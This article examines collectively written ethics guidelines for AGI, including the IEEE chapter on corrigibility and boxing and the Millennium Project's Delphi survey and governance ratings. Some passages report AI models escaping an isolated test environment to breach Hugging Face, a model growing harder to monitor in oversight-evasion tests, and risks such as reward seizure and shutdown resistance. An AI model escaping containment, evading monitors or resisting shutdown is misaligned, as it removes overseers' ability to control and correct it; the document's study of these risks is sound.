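# Collectively written ethics guidelines for AGI research: how they are made, what they are meant to change, and whether they work

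## AGI, ethics guidelines and the case for writing them together

Collectively written ethics guidelines for AGI research are published statements of how developers of artificial general intelligence ought to act. Many contributors in different places work them out through a stated procedure. Futurists, engineers and campaigners have proposed such guidelines since the mid-2010s. Their proposals range from open online surveys to a draft "constitution" for the whole world. The proposers all hope that the text, or the conversation around it, will change what developers do.

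Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does as well as people, or better, over a wide range of cognitive tasks, as in *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023). Narrow AI, by contrast, has a limited purpose, such as diagnosing cancer. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and it spread after Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it for a book around 2005, according to Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a survey by the British futurist David Wood.

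Superintelligence is a later stage than AGI. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a study by an international network of futures researchers, uses the word only for AI that sets its own goals and acts beyond human control and understanding. Many other writers use it for any AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. Definitions of AGI also vary, which matters for guidelines because the definition determines when their advice starts to apply.

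### What counts as an ethics guideline

An ethics guideline sets out how developers or researchers ought to act, and no court or regulator enforces it as such. A well-known example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. Several other kinds of document look similar.

A professional code applies to members of a profession. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, can expel members who break its Code of Ethics. A technical standard states requirements precisely enough for someone to check them, as auditors do when they certify a company's management of AI against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. In a voluntary commitment, a company publicly promises something the law does not require. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House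 that they would test their systems for security before release, partly with outside experts. A law binds companies whether or not they have promised anything, and those that breach the European Union's AI Act of 2024 risk fines.

The word "guidelines" in a title does not reliably show whether a document is tied to binding law. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* has no legal force, but the European Commission's guidelines on the practices that the AI Act prohibits explain a law that carries penalties. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of supranational documents on AI governance, cites both.

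Most of what organisations have published is unenforced. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) classified 200 documents from 37 countries, 56% of them as plain recommendations, 24% as self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% as proposals for state regulation. About 98% contained guidance without legal force, and only 4.5% contained binding rules (a document could contain both). Fewer than one in five of the government documents proposed anything binding, so the pattern is not only due to the many companies and charities in the sample, which cannot make law.

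### Process and content

People in this field use "framework" to mean two things. A process framework is a plan for how people will write, revise and adopt guidelines. A content framework is an ordered set of principles or questions, regardless of who wrote it.

Green (2016), in an essay for Transpolitica, proposed that people build a shared ethical framework for questions such as the development of reliably "friendly" AI. The essay suggests ways to start the project, structure it and frame its task, but it doesn't tell developers what to do before the framework exists. More commonly, a document states principles but gives readers little idea of whose judgement they reflect. Corrêa and colleagues found that about two thirds of the 200 documents they studied did not identify their authors.

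Some documents combine ethics guidelines with procedures for governing AGI. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, lists values and sixteen commitments, and describes voting and dispute procedures for people who would govern AGI together. But it leaves open whether such a constitution needs a vote, formal adoption or only signatures. It therefore lacks a decision rule, the condition a proposal must meet to enter the final text or take effect.

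Such proposals often describe the process as "structured" and "distributed". A structured process follows stated steps for gathering judgements, showing them to others, revising them and deciding what goes in. A distributed process is spread over many people and places, though input, drafting, decision and enforcement can each be spread widely or kept in a few hands. Anyone could answer Wood's survey, for example, and participants could revise their answers after reading other people's comments, as in a Delphi survey, but the organisers chose which comments to publish. "Multi-stakeholder" is a narrower term, meaning that several kinds of party take part, such as companies, academics, governments and civil society, so a process involving a thousand engineers on five continents would be distributed but not multi-stakeholder.

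### From AI principles to AGI

Guidelines for AI in general came first, and most appeared within a few years. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues examined, 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. They link this surge to a series of public scandals: the 2016 reporting on racial bias in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and, in 2018, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber and the Cambridge Analytica affair.

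The survey that fixed the picture of this period is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and coded the text of each for the values it contained. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Eleven principles emerged, of which five appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
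|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues also found that issuers disagreed about what a principle meant, why it mattered, to whom or what it applied, and how to carry it out, so there was less agreement than the counts suggest. For example, some issuers assigned responsibility to developers and others to institutions or to industry as a whole, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

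AGI was a small part of this wave from early on. In 2016 IEEE, the international engineers' association, included a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence in the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous systems. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference in California, also covered superintelligence.

Efforts devoted wholly to AGI multiplied in 2023, when leading companies were already saying openly that they meant to build it. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported strong support among 51 experts from AGI laboratories, academia and civil society for practices such as outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities. Wood's open survey ran that June (The Millennium Project, *Survey on key open questions about AGI*, 2023), while The Millennium Project was interviewing experts for a larger study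 of its own. The proposal for an AGI constitution followed in 2024.

### The argument for collective AGI guidelines

The advocates seldom set out their case step by step. Put together from what they have written, it runs roughly like this:

1. AGI raises questions that general AI guidelines leave out.
2. A structured process with widely spread participants gives a better founded or more acceptable text than a small group would.
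3. Publishing the text changes what the public and researchers discuss.
4. The text, or the changed discussion, alters what developers do.

So, the advocates conclude, it is worth organising many people to write such guidelines.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. If general guidelines already covered AGI, a separate text would be redundant. If a small group could write an equally good and equally acceptable text, a worldwide process would be hard to justify. The argument could survive without the claim about discussion, since a laboratory might adopt a guideline even if the public ignored it. But if the guidelines had no effect on developers, the only case left for them would be the hope that a good discussion is worth having for its own sake. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that any change that follows will be for the better.

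**AGI's own questions.** The Millennium Project's researchers hold that existing principles mostly address narrow AI, in which they include generative systems. Wood makes the same complaint about public debate. A question of the kind they have in mind appears in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026): should anyone build AGI at all? Most writing on AGI ethics concerns alignment, the problem of making AI pursue goals that fit human values, and the paper's objection is that this work takes the answer to the prior question for granted. (It stops short of recommending a ban.)

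Some doubters think AGI is too vague to write rules about. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) says it is still unclear which capabilities a system would need to qualify. General guidelines may also already address AGI. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists a 2018 review in which Zeng and colleagues found AGI and superintelligence among ten recurrent themes in 27 guidelines. The later count by Corrêa and colleagues can be used to argue that guidelines cover AGI or that they neglect it. They judged only about 2% of documents to be mainly about long-term risks such as misaligned AGI, but 52% to mix near-term and long-term concerns, a category broad enough to include job losses.

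The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* puts the second premise, that the guidelines need many authors, most bluntly. It predicts that any governance of AGI designed only by a small circle of experts and powerful states will fail. In its 2024 study, the network argued that trusted governance would need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AGI specialists. Jobin and colleagues, writing about AI in general, similarly doubted that technical expertise or top-down methods could close the gap between principles and practice, and they called for ways to deliberate over disagreements between regions.

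Not every advocate of writing guidelines collectively claims that it makes them both better founded and more acceptable. Wood insists that the survey is not an opinion poll and that the quality of a comment counts for more than the number of people who share it, which is a claim about finding good answers. People may still be unwilling to accept those answers, and they may accept a mistaken rule because it won a popular vote. The doubters tend to come from the technical disciplines, where writers on AGI ethics have leaned towards government by experts, while philosophers have leaned towards democratic control.

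Changing the discussion is the declared purpose of several projects. Wood wants to support and improve public discussion of the transition to AGI, and Green hoped that a shared framework would let people argue with fewer misunderstandings, even if they still disagreed in the end. The Millennium Project planned to distribute scenarios of the future widely to broaden and deepen the conversation, according to a presentation of the study by the Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC, 2023).

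Few people argue outright that guidelines cannot help bring the debate about AGI safety into public life, and critics mostly object to the next step in the argument. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* describes a debate that had moved from the fringe into public and political life by 2023, just as large companies were announcing AGI as their goal. Those companies and their products may account for most of that shift, which would leave little for guidelines to explain.

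Proponents of collective guidelines often hope to influence developers indirectly, by informing others who can compel or persuade them. The Millennium Project presents its final report as a way to give policymakers, business leaders and citizens the understanding to manage AGI wisely, and Wood likewise speaks of helping society's leaders govern the transition. Others expect a more direct effect. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) says common standards let developers coordinate around shared goals, though it also cites a warning that principles without enforcement can remain symbolic.

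This premise has by far the most declared opponents. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) reports that critics call many guidelines "toothless". *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that such documents have changed the design of AI systems, but it relies on a 2019 paper by Brent Mittelstadt, published when most guidelines were barely two years old. Experts were also pessimistic about the prospects in Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), which drew on responses from 602 people. The harshest critics suspect ethics washing, in which a company publishes ethical statements to look responsible or prevent regulation but carries on as before.

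### Uptake and influence

Both sides of that dispute can easily count a guideline's uptake (people citing, signing or endorsing it) instead of its influence, which is a change in discussion or conduct that would not have happened without it.

Suppose that a group of researchers publishes a guideline asking laboratories to let outsiders test every new model before release. Laboratory A publicly signs it in March, and outsiders test its next model in June. The laboratory had already booked those testers in January because a large customer insisted, so the guideline changed nothing there, even though the laboratory signed and complied. Laboratory B never signs, but one of its engineers reads the guideline and persuades a manager to delay a release by three weeks so that outsiders can look at the model, and nobody outside the laboratory hears about it.

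Counting signatories would credit the guideline with changing laboratory A and miss its effect on laboratory B. Uptake is public and easy to count, but to establish influence, an investigator has to work out what each laboratory would have done without the guideline. Comparing conduct before and after publication is not enough. Laboratory A, for example, began outside testing after it signed, but for unrelated reasons.

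## Why AGI would need guidelines of its own

Anyone who wants to test whether general guidelines leave out AGI's own questions first has to know which systems count as AGI.

### Two definitions, applied to one AI agent

The Millennium Project's researchers describe AGI as a system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. David Wood sought a minimal definition for the Transpolitica survey. He counts a system as artificial if it runs without human help once started. It is intelligent if it can predict future observations from data, work out which interventions would push events in a given direction, devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge, and learn from its wrong predictions. It is general if it does all this at least as well as people in every domain that interests them, including the arts, politics and war. It must also be able to work out, without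 help, how to improve itself as well as people could.

Under Wood's definition, an AGI must do at least as well as people in every domain, but it need not be conscious, understand what it observes or choose its own goals. The Millennium Project's description does not require a system to match people in every domain, but it does require one that edits its own code, whereas Wood's AGI only has to identify what to change.

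Several participants in the survey wanted a different definition of AGI. One proposed "all the cognitive abilities of an adult human". Another, who signed as bioshok, found comparison with people too vague and preferred to define AGI by its potential to improve itself into a superintelligence. Kristian Freed noticed that AGI as Wood defines it devises experiments but need not be able to carry them out, so it might depend on people for all its new data.

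These differences matter when classifying a real system. GPT-6 Astra, an AI agent that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can fill out forms, research a topic online, build a website and install software, largely on its own once it has a goal, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. That comes close to acting autonomously. The most relevant test for novel problems is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says the higher score does not prove AGI because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

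The condition about editing its own code is harder to judge. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier models played a major role in supervising Astra's training. So AI models are helping to build their successors, but this is still some way from a model that rewrites itself. Someone could call Astra an AGI in the Millennium Project's sense only if they accept this as a form of self-editing.

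Astra falls short of Wood's definition more clearly. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Neither figure comes with a human score for comparison, but both are hard to reconcile with matching people in every domain. A training run that earlier models helped to supervise is also far from a system that improves itself unaided.

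A guideline for AGI might therefore cover Astra already, or might not take effect for years, depending on whose definition its authors chose.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is similar to Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which depended on whether a system could replace human brains in industrial and military operations.

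OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke more loosely at the launch briefing. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and that he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Brockman added that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. He also conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes both remarks from a report in The New Stack. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

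Other prominent people also disagreed. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best a marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in a definition that Marcus shared (Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports both statements). Because such statements conflict, a laboratory that relied on them to decide when to start following AGI guidelines would have no clear starting point.

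### What the general guidelines left out

The best-known evidence that general guidelines neglect AGI is *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compares 21 prominent guidelines. Hagendorff counted a topic only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they mentioned every topic only briefly. By this count, 15 guidelines covered safety or cybersecurity and 12 covered human oversight and control, both of which would matter greatly for AGI. But Hagendorff reported that none discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI, threats to humanity's existence, or machine consciousness. He suspected this was because most guideline authors had a background in computer science, where he believed experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd.

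Hagendorff's sample contradicts the finding, at least as people usually understand it. It includes IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which has a chapter on AGI and superintelligence, as well as the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI. The sentence about malevolence might still be true on a narrow reading, since the IEEE committee worried about harm from badly specified goals, not from evil systems. The finding about consciousness is easier to defend, because the IEEE draft mentions the moral weight of AI systems only in passing, which would not have met Hagendorff's threshold. Some of the most prominent general guidelines had therefore addressed AGI, though the rest of the sample may still have omitted it.

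### What guidelines for AGI add

The IEEE chapter is the most concrete example of guidance on AGI that a general list of principles leaves out. The committee, chaired by Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, started from the worry that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. For instance, a system might seize control of its reward signal, or acquire resources and protect itself from interference because both help with almost any goal. The committee therefore wanted research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grew, and to cultivate a "safety mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system could go wrong.

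The committee asked teams to build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, including ways to "box" them, or cut them off from the outside world. It also asked for corrigible systems, which help operators shut them down or modify them, or at least do not resist.

But the committee wanted teams to make systems "safe by design" rather than rely on boxes. If everything went to plan, the boxes, tripwires and monitors would turn out to be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. The committee thought safety would be hard for teams to add late, and compared this to a problem with the C programming language. C's designers chose a way of storing text that saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflow attacks. Decades later, buffer overflows were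 still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities.

If a system improves itself, a safety test may soon be out of date. General guidelines usually assume that people will use the same system the team tested. The committee asked for systems that fail gracefully even after an unexpected, rapid gain in capability, and for enough understanding of how a system works to be sure it will stay safe through such a gain.

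The committee also proposed review boards of impartial experts to follow each project from its start. Each project would decide in advance which events trigger a special review. The committee's examples were a system that dramatically outperforms expectations, rapidly improves itself or fails to be corrigible. Setting these triggers is probably the most practical idea in the chapter, because a laboratory would then know when to stop and examine its system.

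The committee noted that researchers may have to consider the moral weight of certain AI systems, or of simulations those systems produce. It offered no rule for treating such systems and left these and other questions to the review boards. This is little guidance, but a general guideline that treats AI only as a tool cannot cover the question at all.

Seven of the guidelines in Hagendorff's table already discussed military uses of AI or an arms race. Hagendorff argued that a race, or even talk of one, makes developers less likely to take precautions or to cooperate. The reward for being first may be larger with AGI. Wood's survey listed forces that could hasten AGI, including commercial pressure to be first to market and geopolitical pressure not to be left behind. It also named an arms race among the ways AI might cause a billion deaths.

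Guidelines are also weakest against racing, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to the others. The IEEE committee's recommendation that developers share safety research and tools helps a little, since it makes precautions easier for every laboratory to take.

### What became of the IEEE chapter

IEEE released a second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017 and again invited comments, which it published in *EADv2 Feedback*. The finished first edition appeared in 2019 with eleven chapters, none of them about AGI.

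In the acknowledgements of the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE thanked three committees whose chapters it had been unable to include "for timing reasons". The chapters covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality. Each could still appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once it had completed its review and IEEE had accepted it. Nothing in this suggests that IEEE rejected the AGI committee's advice. Still, the first edition leaves out the advice on corrigibility and review boards for AGI, even though it runs to about 108,000 words by Hagendorff's count, more than twice the length of the 2016 draft.

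Gülen (2025), in *AGI ethics checklist proposes ten key elements*, describes a more recent checklist for the periods before, at and after the arrival of AGI, without naming the person who drew it up. Its ten headings include alignment, economic impacts, national security, moral status, off-switches and existential risk, a wider range than in the IEEE chapter, which has little about jobs or intellectual property. But the checklist contains only questions, so a developer could work through all of them without changing anything. On shutdown, the questions are whether an off-switch will be possible, whether an AGI might defeat it, and how such concerns will affect the path to AGI, whereas the IEEE committee told developers to build systems that do not resist being switched off.

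### Objections to a separate label

Without an agreed definition of AGI, it is hard to tell when a guideline for it applies. Marcus's complaint that declaring victory without a definition "muddies the waters" applies to people who write guidelines as much as to Huang. The IEEE committee largely avoided this problem by tying its advice to rising capability and its reviews to particular events. A laboratory can notice that its system resisted a shutdown without first deciding whether the system is an AGI.

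OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, works similarly. Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. According to Fried, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after concluding that the model might reach the threshold, and restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

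Another option is to divide AGI into parts. A commentary on Mondaq separates reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience, and moral or social behaviour. According to the commentary, AI has so far matched people only in reasoning. Rules about shutdown could then apply as systems become able to act, and rules about moral status could be added if there is evidence of inner experience.

These replies work, but the better people can write the advice without the word AGI, the less reason there is for AGI guidelines rather than better guidelines for all capable AI.

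Present systems create the same pressure because they already raise most of these questions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack, according to *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a Guardian story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Fried reports that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious, but said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

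Defenders of AGI guidelines can fairly answer that people thinking about AGI had written down the relevant advice ten years earlier. The committee's warning against treating a box as the first line of defence looks sensible after a summer in which a box failed. But this supports the chapter's advice more than its "AGI" label. The label could even do harm, because a laboratory whose agents had escaped could say that the guidelines applied only to AGI, which it had not yet built.

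The label is also useful publicity. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. This was not always so. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whatever the technology did, and Brockman welcomed the AGI era a little over four months later. The blog also points out that OpenAI left a result on GDPval out of the launch materials. GDPval is the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the nearest thing it has to a test of the Charter's definition. (The blog accepts that the omission does not show that Astra falls short.)

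Developers should not decide when AGI guidelines apply. Voluntary guidelines would not stop a company from claiming to have AGI for publicity, because it could ignore the duties that go with the claim. If the duties were binding, the company would have a reason to deny that its system was an AGI.

### Which clauses bind anyone today

Hardly any existing guidelines bind the organisations they address. IEEE stated in the 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* that organisations may adopt parts of it at their discretion, and a checklist of questions contains no rules to breach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did affect how the company released Astra, but OpenAI wrote that policy and can rewrite it.

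Governments have not filled the gap. OpenAI submitted Astra to the United States government before release under a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the Trump administration. The agreement's details are not public, and Forlini reports that Brockman declined to explain how the process works. The agreement expressly disclaims any power to approve models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

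The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It identifies those models by their capabilities and the computing power used to train them, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. But the European Commission can itself evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A review board that follows a project from the start, as the IEEE committee wanted, could have examined them earlier, but only if the laboratory had chosen to set one up.

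## How a structured process turns many judgements into one text

Details such as who wrote the questions and how much support a proposal needed partly determine whether a structured process produces a better text than a small group could write. Readers of the finished text rarely see these details.

The organisers first choose the questions. Judgements are then gathered, shared and revised, and a decision rule is applied to them. Finally, someone drafts the text. Some projects change this order. For instance, IEEE writes a draft before it asks the public for judgements.

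Choosing the questions and drafting the text can affect the guidelines as much as the judgements themselves. Suppose 200 engineers rate ten proposed rules for testing AGI. Each engineer has an equal say in the ratings, but whoever wrote the ten rules has already limited what the engineers can rate. And if the process doesn't specify how the ratings determine which rules are kept, whoever drafts the final text can keep one that most of the engineers disliked.

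### The Delphi survey

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi survey in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a meeting would give. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four defining features: participants are anonymous, they answer more than once, the organisers control what participants learn about one another's answers, and the result is a statistical average.

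In the classical version, participants use the first round to name the issues they think are important. The organisers merge these into a questionnaire, which participants answer with numbers in the second round. The organisers then send back the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. They may ask anyone outside that range to give reasons, which the others read without knowing who wrote them. Everyone can then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the final average is the group's judgement.

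Say a panel is estimating how many weeks of outside testing a new model needs. The median is six and the middle half of the answers lies between four and ten, but one participant says thirty, because some failures only appear after months of use. In a meeting, the others might ignore this argument because it came from the youngest person in the room. A Delphi survey shows them the argument without saying who made it, and they can raise their own estimates without embarrassment.

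Rowe and Wright counted the studies that had compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. In 12 studies they were more accurate than the simple average of judgements from people who never interacted, and in two they were less accurate. But Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. So structure seems to help, but Delphi's structure may be no better than others.

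People who answer anonymously can still feel pressure to conform. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had some participants answer repeatedly without feedback, showed others the group's averages, and showed others people's reasons without the averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their answers, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The other participants made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright warn that showing only an average can bring back the group pressure Delphi was meant to prevent, and they recommend showing everyone's reasons alongside it.

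This research mostly concerns questions with answers that someone can check, such as the point spread of a football game, rather than questions of value, such as whether an AGI should always identify itself as AI. It therefore provides some reason to trust a Delphi panel's estimate of whether a shutdown mechanism would work, but little evidence about the panel's choice of values.

Who is on the panel matters even for factual questions. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field, and less accurate on others. Rowe and Wright recommend mixing specialities so that the panel's combined knowledge covers the whole problem. But members of a broad AGI panel will then be rating items outside their own fields, such as diplomats rating software or programmers rating treaties.

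The real-time version has no rounds. Theodore Gordon, a co-founder of The Millennium Project, and Adam Pease introduced it in 2006 to save time. Participants see the group's answers as they come in and can return to change their own. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* points out that they see only the answers given so far. Participants who answer early and don't return therefore react to only a handful of people, while late ones react to nearly the whole panel.

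Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, tested whether multi-round and real-time Delphi surveys give the same result. They randomly assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to a three-round or a real-time survey. Both surveys covered the same 92 outcomes, to decide which ones researchers should measure in every trial of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a brain disorder in newborns. In the real-time survey, 83% of participants finished, compared with 54% who completed all rounds of the three-round survey.

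The two surveys prioritised 26 of the 92 outcomes differently. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since two random halves of one group would also sometimes disagree. Most people in the real-time survey never changed a score. Among those who did, late joiners conformed more, ending up closer to the group's average than early joiners. Quirke and colleagues still saw considerable benefits in the real-time version, which lost fewer people and took 14 weeks instead of 20.

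### The Millennium Project's three phases

The Millennium Project's study is the most fully documented attempt to use this method for AGI. According to the project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a steering committee in Phase 1 read articles, conference proceedings and online sources, wrote 22 questions and chose 55 experts and prominent figures. It interviewed some of them, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from statements they had already made online. For Sam Altman, for example, it used YouTube and OpenAI's blog.

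When The Millennium Project (2026) announced the final report on all three phases, it described all of this as interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers. But people quoted from a blog did not answer the committee's questions and had no chance to revise their views after reading what the others said.

The last of the 22 questions asked what else needed attention. In response, Jaan Tallinn, of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out a trade-off between sophisticated criteria and ones that are easy to enforce. Tallinn said one emerging compromise was to limit how much computing power developers may use to build a system, since this amount can be measured and audited. None of the 41 requirements the organisers proposed in Phase 2 set such a limit, although one of their models for world governance would have placed the most powerful chips under international supervision.

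Phase 2 was a real-time Delphi survey, open from November 15 to December 31, 2023. The Millennium Project recruited a broader panel through its branches around the world and other contacts. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. Men made up 76% of those who gave their gender. The panel included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two science fiction authors, and four of the nine members of the study's own team.

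Participants scored the 41 requirements and rated five governance models. They could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own, which fits Rowe and Wright's advice to share reasons. But the report does not record how many people came back or changed a score, so it is unclear whether the panel deliberated for six weeks or most of its members filled in a questionnaire once.

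Later descriptions present the panel as larger or more expert than it was. The Millennium Project now says that 335 people assessed the proposals, but that is close to the number who signed in. The publisher of a book on AGI governance by Glenn, the organisation's chief executive, advertises the latest thinking of "300 AGI experts", although the organisers deliberately included people who were not AGI experts in Phase 2.

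For Phase 3, five authors wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project (2024) named them as Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Glenn. All but Goertzel held posts in the organisation. The final report came out in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the survey closed.

### How much the ratings mean

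The panel agreed most on keeping people in control. On the survey's scale, 75% gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening. The rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI received a 9 or 10 from 74%, and a ban on unauthorised people or machines operating or changing an AGI from 73%. For an off-switch that works both by hand and automatically when an AGI breaks its operating rules, the share was 70%. Only 28% or 29% scored the least popular requirements that highly. With gaps this wide, a few extra participants would not have changed which requirements ranked highest.

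The meaning of a score is less clear. One participant liked the idea of governance software but gave it only a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. A participant who gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence did so mostly to make informed discussion of the subject more likely. The scores thus combine views on how good an idea is, whether it would work, and what message a high score would send. Counting only 9s and 10s also hides moderate support, because a requirement that everyone scored 8 would get 0%.

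The Millennium Project also ranked five models of global governance by the share of participants who expected each to be highly or very highly effective. The published figures are 51%, 47%, 45%, 42% and 41%. The first two are each a point higher than the figures calculated from the report's raw counts, probably because the organisers added percentages they had already rounded.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Ratings |
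|---|---|---|---|
| Body of several kinds of party, working with narrow AI systems | 90 (50%) | 35 (20%) | 179 |
| UN agency for AGI, with some functions left to other international bodies | 85 (46%) | 45 (24%) | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 (45%) | 46 (25%) | 187 |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 75 (42%) | 64 (36%) | 180 |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 (41%) | 49 (26%) | 190 |

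The leading model would have fallen to second place if eight of the 90 people who favoured it had chosen the middle option, "50/50", instead. Three such changes would have put the UN agency for AGI below decentralised AGI.

The results depend just as much on who joined. If 15 more supporters of decentralised AI had taken part, rating that model high and the leading one low, decentralised AGI would have risen to 49% and the leading model would have dropped to 46%. Even in a random sample of 180 people, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points. These participants chose whether to take part, so the real error could be larger, and nobody can calculate it from the ratings.

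Readers learn more from the low ratings than from the ranking. The plan to put the most powerful chips under international supervision had by far the most opponents, at 64. Its supporters outnumbered its opponents by only 11, while the agency with two divisions, ranked just below it, had 29 more supporters than opponents. Some opponents of the chip plan thought it came too late or would give hackers an attractive target.

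The organisers' wording may have affected the results too. They compared decentralised AGI to the internet, which they said no one owns, and named SingularityNET, the network that Goertzel runs, as an example. One participant called the claim about the internet a dangerous oversimplification. Others predicted that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, which doesn't address whether it would be effective. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to use balanced questions without emotive terms or irrelevant information.

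The leading model was also close to one the organisers already liked. An appendix to the Phase 1 report, drawn from a paper by Glenn, listed seven possible models and said that a "TransInstitution", a body that brings together several kinds of party, could be the most effective. Phase 2 participants may simply have agreed with Glenn, but they chose from a short list that Glenn's organisation had drawn up, so their choice is less impressive than if they had arrived at the model themselves.

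### From ratings to recommendations

The Millennium Project's report gives no rule for using the scores to choose what to recommend, and its recommendations do not follow any obvious score threshold.

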